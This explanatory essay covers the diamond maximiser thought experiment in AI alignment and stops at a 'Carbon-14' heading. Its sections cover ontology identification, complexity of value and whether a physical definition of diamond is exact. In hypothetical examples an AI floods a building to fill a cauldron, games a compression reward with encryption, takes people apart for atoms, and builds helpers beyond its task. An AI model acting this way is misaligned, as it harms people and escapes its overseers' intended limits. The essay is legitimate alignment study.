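# The diamond maximiser thought experiment and what it shows about specifying goals in physical terms

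## What is the diamond maximiser problem?

The diamond maximiser is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. The task is to describe a computer program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on the risks of advanced AI, posed the problem on 27 April 2015 in *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia he had helped set up. He called it a difficult open problem and meant it as an exercise to find out what people do not yet understand about giving a machine a goal.

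The problem is to write a program that, once running, should lead to "around as much diamond as is physically possible for an agent to create", where an agent is anything that chooses actions in order to bring about some result. The programmer can use a computer far larger than any that could physically exist, though still finite. The goal also appears easy to state, since diamond is carbon whose atoms each bond to four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky picked diamond because it seems to have an exact physical definition, and he gave a longer version of this one. The environment, however, is as rich and complicated as the real one.

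Three months later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a more concrete version in a post called *MIRI's Approach*. In this version, the computer is the size of Jupiter, runs Python, and has access to the internet and to a number of robotic factories and laboratories. *MIRI's Approach* asks readers what they would type to make the machine produce diamond, pretending that they do not care how it does so or what it takes apart to get the carbon.

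A solution would be a formula or program complete enough for a machine with sufficient speed and memory to execute. It need not run on real hardware or finish in a reasonable time. A program that included the step "estimate how much diamond this future contains" without specifying how to do it would be incomplete. The solution must also maximise diamond specifically, so a program that reliably filled the universe with another crystal would fail.

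### Why the computer is so large

Most open problems in computing are problems of speed, and theorists assume unlimited computing power to set speed aside. The standard illustration is chess, which the reference entry *Unbounded analysis* treats at length. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He concluded correctly that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while moves in chess do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations, which is finite because a game without captures or pawn moves eventually counts as a draw. No computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, after 47 years and several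 new ideas. But after 1950 programmers knew what kind of work a chess program had to do. A faster machine would not have helped Poe, because he lacked that knowledge.

MIRI made the same distinction in AI research, between problems that people can solve in principle but not yet in practice and problems that nobody can solve even in principle. In 2015 computers were still poor at answering questions about pictures, but MIRI's researchers could describe a brute-force program that would get very good at it, given an indestructible box that posed the questions and scored the answers. They could not describe a program for making diamond. If nobody can describe one even for a computer of unlimited power, the obstacle isn't speed and is more likely a lack of the right concepts.

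That inference seems sound, but it covers only programs that someone writes by hand. A machine that acquired its goal through training might make diamonds even if no one had been able to specify how. Whether that could happen is a separate dispute.

The method also has known weaknesses. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would expose may go unnoticed. A theorist can also hide the whole difficulty in an undefined term. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of a philosopher who says that an ideal chess program should pick the move with the greatest "goodness", assigns goodness a symbol, and never explains how to compute it. The remedy is to keep asking whether one could write the code yet.

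MIRI sketched a program for maximising diamond. The program has to build a model of the world from its inputs, predict what would happen under various plans, and rank the predicted futures so that it can carry out a plan that leads to a good one. To rank futures by how much diamond they contain, it must find whatever represents carbon atoms and the bonds between them in each prediction, and count them. Nobody could write the function that does this. MIRI added that it also did not know how to brute-force the other steps for an agent acting in the real world.

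A theorist can also simplify the problem so much that the interesting difficulty disappears. This is one reason Yudkowsky's computer, though impossibly large, is still a physical object in the universe it acts on. An agent running on it could damage its own hardware (alignment researchers call this the anvil problem, after an agent that drops an anvil on its head). It might rewrite its own code or build helpers, and would then need the new code or helpers to keep the old goal. It might also meet other agents able to predict its choices. In a comment on the entry, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested that it might be easier to imagine a world full of idealised computers that can answer questions about machines of their own kind. An agent could then reason about itself with no limits on computation, and the theorist would not have to take on the whole of AI at once.

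Yudkowsky proposed a simplified version, the unreflective diamond maximiser. Its computer is outside physics and interacts with the world only through its inputs and outputs, and no other agent predicts it. This removes most of the complications just listed, but the problem remains unsolved. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a single difficulty accounts for most of what is left.

### Utility functions, ontologies and ontology shifts

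Theorists usually state an agent's goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. The agent tries to make this number as high as possible on average. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might value staying dry with free hands at 10, staying dry with an umbrella at 8, and getting wet at 0. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home averages 0.7 × 10 = 7 and taking it gives 8, so she takes it. The numbers can stand for anything an agent might care about. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses the total number of paperclips in the universe as its example, and cites the theorem from economics that a utility function can represent the preferences of any rational agent.

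To take the average, the agent needs a model of the world. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, the model includes a rule for how each action changes the state of the world. Once the agent has settled on a policy π, meaning a way of choosing its actions, the model gives a probability to every possible history τ. The expected utility of the policy is then

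$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \pi)\, u(\tau)$$

and the agent picks the policy for which this sum is largest. For a diamond maximiser, u(τ) would be the amount of diamond in the history τ. On paper that looks like a solution. But τ is a history as the agent's model describes it, and somebody has to define u so that it works on descriptions of that kind.

The ontology of a model is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. Every model leaves some things out. A street map's ontology includes roads, junctions and house numbers, but not potholes or the people in the houses.

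A model can be wrong even when its ontology is adequate. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a pizza drone with a mislabelled map. The drone will go to the wrong door, but correcting the labels doesn't change what an order to deliver to number 12 means.

An ontology shift is a change in the agent's model that replaces or splits the concepts used to state its goal. Suppose a shopper has an instruction to buy vitamin B, written when chemists thought vitamin B was a single substance. Chemists then found that the name covered several. The shopper now knows more than the person who wrote the instruction, and cannot follow it as written. He might buy all of the vitamins, the one that prevents the illness the writer had in mind, or whichever was most plentiful in the old preparation. Learning more chemistry will not settle which of these counts as following the instruction.

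People usually manage without an exact rule, but a program needs one. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a companion to Yudkowsky's entry, describes two gaps in any diamond goal that a programmer writes by hand. First, the programmer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since whatever the definition mentions, such as protons or quarks, may turn out to consist of something else. Second, even a programmer whose physics is perfect may not know how the agent's model represents diamonds, and so may be unable to connect the definition to anything in the model.

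The gap over physics arises when the goal's description of diamond doesn't match the physics of the actual world. The gap over representation can remain even if the description is correct, because a programmer who inspected a model that the agent had learned for itself would find many numbers, none of them labelled "carbon". Ontology identification is the problem of closing both gaps, by making a goal refer to the same things in the world however the agent comes to represent them. Yudkowsky expected this difficulty to remain in the unreflective version of the problem.

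### The difference from the paperclip maximiser

The better-known paperclip maximiser looks almost identical in form to the diamond maximiser. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an agent that takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Its utility grows in proportion to the number of paperclips and the seconds each one lasts. Another version of the entry dates the idea to around 2003 and connects it with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

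The paperclip story assumes that an agent already has an unwanted goal and follows the consequences. The agent seeks matter and energy because both can become paperclips. It does not change its utility function, because an agent with some other goal would make fewer paperclips. It does not hate people, but they are made of atoms that it can use for something else. A later entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, presents this as the canonical illustration of how an AI built competently and without malice could destroy humanity while pursuing something people would consider almost worthless.

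In the diamond problem, we assume that maximising diamond is the goal we want, and we ignore any damage the agent does in pursuing it. The open question is how a programmer could give a machine this goal at all, so that the quantity the agent maximises tracks the amount of diamond in the world. The paperclip story starts with an agent that already has its goal. If MIRI was right in 2015 that nobody knew how to program a computer to pursue a goal of this sort, then nobody knew how to build a paperclip maximiser on purpose either.

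### Earlier statements of the difficulty

Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* had already described what happens to an agent's goal when its model of the world changes. De Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI), credited conversations with Roko Mijic in 2009. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so a programmer can state the goal in terms of atoms. If a quantum model then replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all.

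De Blanc wrote the old ontology as O₀ and the new one as O₁. (He used "ontology" to mean the agent's model itself, a slightly broader sense than the one above.) The utility function assigns numbers to states of O₀ but not to states of O₁, the model the agent now believes. Until something translates the goal, the agent cannot compare plans. This is the ontological crisis of the title. De Blanc proposed a translation method for small models and described it as ad hoc.

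He also saw that defining the goal over the agent's inputs would avoid the crisis altogether, since those stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. He found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about how it changes its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

His paper also describes the gap over representation. A programmer who writes a utility function by hand has to understand the ontology it refers to, which is usually possible if the programmer designed that ontology but may not be if the agent learned it from experience. Later the same year, Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed such agents, with utility functions that refer to objects in a model the agent has to learn. Hibbard acknowledged that the programmer's description of an object might match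 nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent either fails or keeps searching, but he expected the approach to work for agents designed to act in the physical world.

Shortly before Yudkowsky's entry, Nate Soares (2015) raised the gap over physics again in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, arguing that a theory of intelligent learning should not presuppose that present-day physics is correct. He pointed out that reality looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries, and that a machine meant to surpass its programmers' scientific knowledge must be able to adapt to surprises as large as the overturning of Newtonian physics.

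Yudkowsky's problem requires more than de Blanc's. De Blanc started from two finished models, both open to inspection, and looked for a translation from one to the other. A diamond maximiser builds its models as it goes, and its programmer has to write the goal before seeing any of them.

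## Why choose diamonds instead of human values?

Nobody particularly wants a universe full of diamond. Yudkowsky chose it to separate two possible reasons why alignment is hard. What people want may be too complicated to write down, or programmers may not know how to make a machine pursue any goal in the outside world, even one with a short description. With diamond as the goal, the first problem should disappear, so any remaining difficulty must have another cause.

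In an early draft of his entry, preserved in the revision history on the discussion site LessWrong, he explained that he had specified diamonds "rather than paperclips" because a crisp definition would be easier to state. Whether something is a paperclip depends partly on its use. A microscopic loop of steel has the right shape but can't hold paper, so it isn't obvious whether it counts. Diamond at least appears to avoid this ambiguity.

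### Complexity of value

Complexity of value is the claim that no short, simple description captures what humans value. The usual measure of complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A very short program can produce a million alternating 0s and 1s, but the shortest program that reproduces the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to more or less list them.

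Arbital's *Complexity of value* starts from the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, fairness, freedom and adventure. Treating freedom as a means to happiness would shorten the list. That works for someone with little influence, who can make people slightly happier by making them slightly freer. But an agent with unlimited influence that cared only about happiness would produce a great many brains set to maximum happiness, and freedom would play no part.

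Arbital illustrates the difficulty of conveying such values with an imaginary exchange about "worthwhile happiness". The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After the programmer corrects it, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a person living in a simulation. The programmer explains that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmer's answers adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply.

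A nearly complete description of human values may be nearly worthless. Suppose an exact specification takes 1,000 bytes and the programmer supplies 950. If the missing 50 bytes said that somebody has to be conscious to enjoy the good life described in the rest, the result could have none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not reach a person 90 per cent similar to your friend.

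None of this proves that human values have no short description. Arbital offers a counting argument that almost no 1,000-byte string has a description even ten bytes shorter, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. But this applies to strings picked at random, and human values came from evolution and culture, so a short rule could still lie behind them. The failure of past attempts to find one, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, seems better evidence. The claim also applies only to an AI that has to be complete when its builders finish it. One that kept learning from people might start from a much shorter program.

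Arbital uses the diamond maximiser as its benchmark for a simple agent. According to the entry, if an AI that pursued real value were barely more complex than a diamond maximiser, building a good one might not be especially hard. This assumes that a diamond maximiser would itself be fairly easy to build, which Yudkowsky's problem calls into question.

### What a crisp goal is meant to remove

A programmer can define diamond in a few sentences and so avoid the long exchange about happiness. Yudkowsky thought a crisp goal should in theory also avoid two difficulties that arise when an agent searches very hard for the best outcome.

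Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring outcome to be an extreme case that nobody wanted. In an example from Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, someone asks an AI to fill a cauldron and gives it a utility function that rises with the amount of water. Four thousand buckets score higher than four, so the AI floods the building. The owner then changes the utility to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. The AI calculates that adding four buckets and stopping has a 99.9 per cent chance of success. Building helpers to refill the cauldron if something goes wrong would raise the chance to 99.99 per cent, so it builds them. According to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, such results generally happen because maximising some features of an outcome tends to push the features left out of the score to extreme values.

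An unforeseen maximum is a best-scoring outcome that the programmer never thought of. The Alignment Forum's *unforeseen maximum* takes its example from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed that an AI should maximise the gain in how far it can compress its sensory data, and he expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would score higher by building devices that encrypt long, regular streams of 1s and 0s and later reveal the key. The data look random and hardly compress until the key is revealed, then shrink to almost nothing, so the AI achieves an enormous gain without learning anything about the universe.

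To put this in symbols, let P be the options that the programmer considers and A the much larger set that the agent searches. U is the utility function and V is what the programmer really wants. Write x_P for the option in P with the highest U, and x_A for the one in A. The programmer has an unforeseen maximum when

$$V(x_A) \ll V(x_P)$$

so that the agent's favourite is far worse than the option the programmer had in mind. Edge instantiation is a special case, in which x_A lies at some strange extreme.

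Edge instantiation cannot happen if U and V are the same function, because whatever scores highest is also what the programmer wants most. The diamond problem makes them the same by asking everyone to pretend that they want only diamond. The universe with the most diamond presumably contains no people. That would be a severe case of edge instantiation for anyone who wanted other things as well as diamonds, but it counts as success under the pretence.

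A precisely stated goal can still leave out things people care about. "As much water as possible in contact with the inside of the cauldron" is about as precise as a goal can be, but pursuing it would flood the building. The diamond goal avoids this problem because the thought experiment assumes that nobody cares about anything the goal leaves out.

Even under the pretence, the written definition has to match what people mean by diamonds. Yudkowsky let the reader decide exactly what counts as a chemical bond, provided that the definition had no unforeseen maximum at things people would not recognise as diamonds. The early draft on LessWrong also included the condition, which he later removed, that the physical universe "works something like what we think it does".

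### What stays difficult

Yudkowsky listed the problems that his maximiser would still face even with a simple goal. Most of them arise because its computer is itself a physical object.

Keeping the goal stable when an agent modifies itself is harder than copying a line of code. The old version has to decide whether to trust a new version that may be much cleverer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems of agents that are part of their environment, points to an obstacle from mathematical logic that prevents a reasoning system from consistently trusting more powerful ones.

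An agent has the anvil problem if it does not know that its own computer can break. The clearest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which weighs every computable explanation of its inputs and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI cannot represent its own destruction and, according to *The Problem with AIXI*, stays confident that damage to its body will never corrupt its memories. Punishing it after it has dropped an anvil on itself is too late. Hutter suggested that a human supervisor could lower its reward as it begins to lift the anvil, which might work when someone has foreseen the danger.

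An agent that builds subagents may give them goals that conflict with its own. For example, it might make a machine whose only goal is to collect carbon, and the machine might then keep the carbon rather than let it be made into diamond. *Embedded Agency* adds that an agent can create such subagents by accident, since a wide enough search for good plans or programs may turn up something that runs its own searches for its own goals.

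Other agents create Newcomblike problems, in which someone predicts your choice and acts on the prediction before you choose. In the original puzzle, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Theorists still disagree about whether to take both boxes. A diamond maximiser that met a copy of itself would face a similar problem, because the copy would probably make the same decision.

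Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. For example, you can have a program's complete code and not know what it will print. A vast computer would remove most of this uncertainty, but not all if the world contains other computers as large. Two machines cannot each predict the other by running a full simulation, since each simulation would have to contain the other simulation.

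Naturalised induction is the problem of learning about a universe while being part of it. The agent's theories have to include the agent, and the agent is smaller than the universe, so it can't hold a complete model of even one possible world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel later proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism as a formal theory of this problem. Kosoy explained it in episode 14 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety research.

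The last item is ontology identification.

### How the unreflective version narrows the problem

*Embedded Agency* uses two characters to show what the simplified version changes. Alexei is playing a video game from outside it. He sees the screen and presses buttons, he can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can hurt him. Emmy is playing real life, where she is made of the same material as everything around her and can't fit the world into her mind.

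The full diamond maximiser is in Emmy's position, and the unreflective diamond maximiser is in Alexei's. The unreflective maximiser's computer is outside physics, so nothing in the world can damage or rewrite it, and the anvil problem and self-modification disappear. Yudkowsky rules out Newcomblike problems by assumption. Logical uncertainty is not a problem either, because the computer can work out any consequence it needs and faces no rival machine of equal power. The agent might still build helpers, but it could predict their behaviour like that of any other object. Most of naturalised induction also disappears, although the agent must still work out which physical laws hold and how its camera signals relate to them.

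The simplification still leaves the problem of linking the word "diamond" to whatever the agent's model contains. Yudkowsky therefore made the unreflective version his central illustration of ontology identification. He called it only plausible that no other large difficulty remains. His caution is right, because the claim rests on ruling out a list of known problems, and that list may be incomplete.

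### Does the example show that complexity is not the whole trouble?

Yudkowsky drew a conclusion about alignment in general. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The goal of making diamond is simple.
2. Building an AI that pursues it is still extremely hard, even with unlimited computing power.
3. Whatever makes it hard would also get in the way of building an AI that pursues human values.
4. So alignment is not hard only because human values are complex.

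He did not state the third step in his entry, but Arbital's companion entry on ontology identification comes close to stating it, arguing that people who cannot solve that problem for diamonds probably cannot solve it for much more complicated values. Commenters there objected that the difficulty may be an artefact of the example, because people given that example tend to write the goal by hand. If they are right, the step fails for any AI that gets its goal in another way.

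The evidence that the problem was extremely difficult was weaker than the wording suggests. Nobody had solved it by 2015, but that may be because few people had tried. MIRI said that it chose "uncrowded" problems, meaning ones that ordinary work on making AI more capable was unlikely to address. If a small group hasn't solved a problem after a few years, that is only weak evidence that no solution is within reach.

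*Embedded Agency* gives stronger evidence, a proof that a sensible-looking design fails with a goal even simpler than diamond. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It knows its own program and that it will receive whichever note it takes. It looks for proofs about how much money each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

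If the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0" has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5. That makes the statement true, because the agent does get $5, and in logic an "if" sentence counts as true when its condition is false. The agent's own logic can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5, which means that extra computing power makes the mistake more certain.

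The goal here is extremely simple and doesn't involve human values. But the result concerns only one design, and it depends on the agent reasoning about its own program. The unreflective version of the problem excludes such reasoning, so the result supports the argument only for the full diamond problem. For the unreflective version, the argument has to rely on specific reasons why known ideal agents cannot take diamond as their goal.

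If we replace "extremely hard" with "unsolved", we get a weaker conclusion, which I think is the one to keep. In 2015, a complete and correct formula for human values would not have been enough to build an aligned AI, because nobody knew how to make a machine pursue even the short formula for diamond.

The argument also doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from complexity. Nate Soares later said that most of alignment is about "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", as quoted in the 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. The essay itself argues that MIRI once expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to get an AI to care about them. It holds that OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released that year, made specification look easier because it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person, at least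 in text. On this view, complexity of value mainly shows that an AI has to learn human values instead of having them written in by hand. If that is right, more of the remaining problem is getting an AI to care about its goal, whether that goal is diamonds or human values.

### Christiano's doubt

Paul Christiano commented under Yudkowsky's entry that diamond seemed a good example to have at hand, but he doubted it was "much easier than what we really care about". He gave no argument and added that we would see eventually.

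If he is right, Yudkowsky's conclusion gets stronger, because replacing human values with diamond would have removed little of the difficulty, so little of it could have come from the complexity of value. But the example would be less useful as what Yudkowsky called an "intermediate problem", which people work on because they hope to solve it sooner than the one they care about. If it is nearly as hard, they might as well work on the real problem directly, or look for a much smaller one. The unreflective version is one attempt at a smaller problem, and a toy world with a handful of objects would be another.

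A commenter on Arbital's complexity entry argued that the simplicity of a goal matters less than it seems, because the practical question is whether people are ready to commit irrevocably to one exact specification of what they want. The commenter thought they are not, and still wouldn't be if every human were certain of wanting only diamond. A reply argued that the degree of complexity does matter for modest tasks. An AI could safely paint all the cars pink, without going on to fill the galaxies with pink cars, if there were a simple and robust way to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones. But if drawing that distinction takes a long specification, the builders of quite limited systems have a problem too.

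The thought experiment also assumes that diamond is a simple goal, but the length of a description depends on the language it uses. "Carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms" is a short description for a machine whose model already includes atoms and bonds. If the model is a mass of unlabelled numbers, a full description must also include a translation from those numbers to atoms, and nobody knows how long that would be. Someone who attributes all the difficulty to complexity could therefore reply that diamond was a complex goal all along. But this complexity would come from matching a goal to a model and would have nothing to do with human values in particular, so Yudkowsky's main conclusion would still hold. The conclusion would be harder to defend if the definition of diamond left real choices open, because somebody would then have to judge which cases ought to count, and Yudkowsky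 chose diamond to avoid the need for such judgments.

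## Is "diamond" as exact a target as it looks?

Yudkowsky's full published definition is more detailed than the short version about carbon with four neighbours, and it includes a utility function. An atom is carbon if the strong force holds together six protons in its nucleus, along with any number of neutrons. The atom counts as diamond while it is joined to exactly four other carbon atoms by covalent bonds, which are shared pairs of electrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that all carbon atoms spend in this state. Each atom's time is measured as a Minkowskian interval, which here means the time that would pass on a clock travelling with the atom.

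As a sum over carbon atoms, the utility of a history *h* is

$$U(h) = \sum_{i} \int b_i \, d\tau_i$$

where b_i is 1 while atom *i* has bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms and 0 the rest of the time, and τ_i is the time on that atom's own clock. The choice of clock is sensible. People moving at different speeds measure different durations for the same event, but they all agree on what a clock attached to the atom would read, so the score is the same whoever works it out.

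Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6.0 × 10²³ atoms, so a one-carat stone, which weighs 0.2 grams, contains about 1.0 × 10²² and contributes about 10²² atom-years per year. The exact total is slightly lower because atoms on the surface have at most three carbon neighbours, so they don't count. Diamond's density is 3.52 grams per cubic centimetre, according to *Ultracold Neutron Guide-Coating Facility at U.Winnipeg* (2025), a paper on carbon coatings. A one-carat cube is therefore just under 4 millimetres wide, and only a few atoms in every ten million lie on its faces. If the stone flies past at 0.866 of the speed of light, a clock moving with it runs at √(1 − 0.866²) = 0.5 times the rate of ours, so the stone contributes half as much per year of our time.

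The rule has side effects that the word "diamond" doesn't suggest. A cube of diamond 4 nanometres wide has more than a tenth of its atoms on the surface, so the agent should prefer large stones to dust. It should also avoid moving them at high speed. A stone that lasts a billion years scores as much as a billion similar stones that last one year each, so the agent should strongly favour durability. If some stones could last for ever, many plans would have an infinite score, and the programmer would need to add an end date or some other way of comparing them. These effects are all consistent with wanting diamond, but someone has to decide whether the rule should have them.

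### Exactly three, or exactly four?

The first published wording, in both the definition and the scoring rule, required a carbon atom to be bonded to "exactly three" other carbon atoms. A reader, Malcolm Ocean, quoted the passage in a comment, pointed to diamond's molecular structure and asked, "Shouldn't this be four?" The comments under Yudkowsky's entry include a reply confirming the error and its correction.

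Carbon with three carbon neighbours is graphite, the material in pencils, or graphene, a single sheet of graphite. A maximiser with the first wording would have filled the universe with these, or perhaps with closed cages of carbon such as the 60-atom buckminsterfullerene, which have no edges where atoms would lack a neighbour. It would also have destroyed any diamonds it found, because the atoms inside a diamond have four neighbours and would have scored nothing until the agent turned them into something else. *Diamond-to-graphite transformation under hypersonic impact* (2026) describes a simulation of one way to do that, by firing a projectile at diamond. The researchers then found the graphite by discarding every atom with more than three neighbours.

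This was a slip, and it would be unfair to build a theory on it. It was also easy to catch, because anyone can look up the structure of diamond. But the faulty wording was as precise as the corrected one, and a program could not have detected the error from the wording alone. Ocean noticed it because he already knew what diamond was and could check the definition against that knowledge. A programmer specifying a less familiar goal might have nothing to check the definition against.

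### Materials at the edge of the definition

The corrected wording fits ordinary diamond, whose atoms form a cubic lattice. It also determines whether materials that people may be less sure about count as diamond.

| Material | Arrangement | Share of its carbon atoms that score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diamond | Cubic lattice | Nearly all |
| Hexagonal diamond | Hexagonal lattice | Nearly all |
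| Tetrahedral amorphous carbon | No regular lattice | Up to about 90% |
| Neopentane | Small molecule | 20% |
| Graphite | Stacked flat sheets | Almost none |
| Silicon crystal | Same lattice as ordinary diamond | None, as it has no carbon |

Hexagonal diamond, also called lonsdaleite, is the hardest case to classify by intuition. Live Science's *In physics first, Chinese scientists create rare 'hexagonal diamond'* recounts that researchers predicted it in 1962 and reported making it in the laboratory and finding it in meteorites in 1967. Some scientists, however, thought the meteorite samples were only ordinary diamond with badly stacked layers. In 2025, *General approach for synthesizing hexagonal diamond by heating post-graphite phases*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, reported making it in nearly pure form. In March 2026, another Chinese team published a method for making pure pieces about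 1.5 millimetres across by squeezing well-ordered graphite at about 200,000 times atmospheric pressure.

Every atom in hexagonal diamond has four carbon neighbours. The physicist Li Zhu (2026), in *Vibrational spectroscopy identifies the bond asymmetry of hexagonal diamond*, calculated that three of the four bonds are 1.537 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) long and the fourth is 1.561. Two recent measurements conflict on whether the fourth bond is longer or shorter than the others. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't include bond length, so the dispute doesn't affect the score.

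A programmer who wanted only cubic diamond could exclude the hexagonal kind, but the definition would have to cover more than each atom's nearest neighbours. Seen along any bond in cubic diamond, the three other bonds at the near end fall in the gaps between the three at the far end. In hexagonal diamond, the same is true along three of each atom's four bonds, but along the fourth the two sets line up. The definition could require the cubic pattern along every bond. But ordinary stones often contain stacking faults, thin slices in which the atoms have the hexagonal arrangement, and those slices would then score nothing. Chemistry can't settle whether they should count as diamond.

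Tetrahedral amorphous carbon is a hard coating in which most atoms have four neighbours but the atoms form no repeating pattern. In *Machine-learning-driven simulated deposition of carbon films* (2020), Caro, Csányi and colleagues simulated how such films grow when carbon atoms strike a surface. About 90 per cent of the atoms in the densest films had four neighbours, which matches the highest values from experiments. *Molecular augmented dynamics* (2025) reports a simulated sample with 91.3 per cent. The share rises gradually with density, from 0.9 per cent at 1.5 grams per cubic centimetre to 88.1 per cent at 3.5 in *A Transferable Machine-Learned Potential Enabling Large-Scale Copper-Carbon Simulations* (2026). Materials scientists call the dense films "diamond-like", which suggests they don't consider them diamond. Under Yudkowsky's definition, such a film counts for about nine-tenths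 as much as a diamond of the same weight.

Neopentane is a gas at room temperature. Each molecule has a central carbon atom bonded to four others, each of which carries three hydrogen atoms. The central atom satisfies the definition, so neopentane scores a fifth of what the same carbon would score as diamond, although nobody would call the gas one-fifth diamond. Larger molecules can score higher. In one hypothetical molecule with 17 carbon atoms, five would qualify, though some calculations suggest that it is too crowded to exist. As molecules in the shape of diamond fragments get larger, the qualifying share approaches 100 per cent, and the definition sets no size at which a molecule becomes a diamond.

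The goal also gives no score to other materials with diamond's crystal structure. A post on an American Mathematical Society blog explains that silicon, germanium and tin can all form this structure, in which each atom has four neighbours.

### Which would a maximiser make?

This chemistry was not written with a diamond maximiser in mind, so the ranking that follows is an inference from the scoring rule. A carbon atom can contribute at most one atom-year per year on its own clock, and an atom inside a perfect diamond already does. Another material can at best match diamond's score per carbon atom per year, so it would need some other advantage to achieve a higher total, such as needing fewer resources to make or lasting longer.

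Only one in five carbon atoms in neopentane would score, and the agent would also have to supply twelve hydrogen atoms for each one that did. In amorphous carbon, about nine in ten would score. Because every year of bonding counts, an agent might lay down amorphous carbon first, if that were quicker, and turn it into crystal later. An agent planning over billions of years would end up with crystal.

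Hexagonal diamond does count as much as cubic diamond toward the agent's goal. Zhu calculated that it holds 27.7 thousandths of an electronvolt more energy per atom than cubic diamond, or about 45 joules for a one-carat stone, roughly the energy needed to lift a kilogram bag four and a half metres. Presses usually produce cubic diamond because it takes less energy to form, according to *Hexagonal Diamond Has Been Developed by Chinese Researchers* (2026), an account by NSFC, China's main funder of basic science. Hexagonal diamond resists oxidation better, but starts turning cubic at higher temperatures and pressures. The agent would probably make mostly cubic diamond, and few people who wanted diamond would object if it made some hexagonal diamond too.

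So the definition gives partial credit to a gas and most of the credit to a coating, but it would still lead the agent to make diamond. That seems to meet Yudkowsky's condition about unforeseen maximums, since giving a material undeserved credit does no harm if the agent has no reason to choose it.

### What counts as a bond?

Yudkowsky did not define "bound" or say how to score an atom whose quantum state combines bonded and unbonded possibilities. Chemists' own definition of a bond is little help to a programmer. IUPAC's *bond* (2025), an entry in the compendium of the international body that standardises chemical terms, requires the forces between two atoms or groups to produce something stable enough to make it "convenient for the chemist to consider it as an independent 'molecular species'". This works well among chemists, but a program would first need definitions of a chemist and of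 what chemists find convenient.

People who simulate carbon usually replace this with a distance. The simulation of diamond turning into graphite counted two atoms as bonded if they were less than 1.7 ångströms apart. Caro and colleagues used 1.9, and mention that 1.85 is also common. The usual length of a carbon-carbon bond is 1.54, so any of these leaves a margin. But the Californian laboratory SLAC (2011) reported a molecule with a carbon-carbon bond of 1.704 ångströms, which the 1.7 cut-off would miss. Chemists had made it by joining two diamondoids, molecules built like tiny pieces of diamond, which are so bulky that the bond between them stretches.

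A generous cut-off can instead count too many neighbours. In one of the films that Caro and colleagues simulated, 1.2 per cent of the deposited atoms had five neighbours within 1.9 ångströms, so they would score nothing under a rule that demands exactly four. The neighbours' average distances, from nearest to furthest, were 1.462, 1.505, 1.546, 1.602 and 1.756 ångströms. With a cut-off of 1.7 ångströms, an atom with those distances has four neighbours and scores fully. The researchers also studied the electrons around such atoms and found that the fifth neighbour contributes very little bonding. They suggested calling the arrangement "4+1", which is a fair description but doesn't settle whether a program should score the atom 0 or 1.

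In a good diamond crystal, each atom has four neighbours at about 1.54 ångströms and the next nearest are at about 2.52, so all of these cut-offs give the same answer. The danger is that something other than diamond might also satisfy a rule about distances. For example, an agent could look for a way to pin carbon atoms at the right spacing without real bonds. That method would have to beat real diamond, which holds together with no upkeep, and this seems unlikely. But nobody has proved it impossible, and an agent with unlimited computing power would search far more arrangements than any chemist has.

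### Carbon-14

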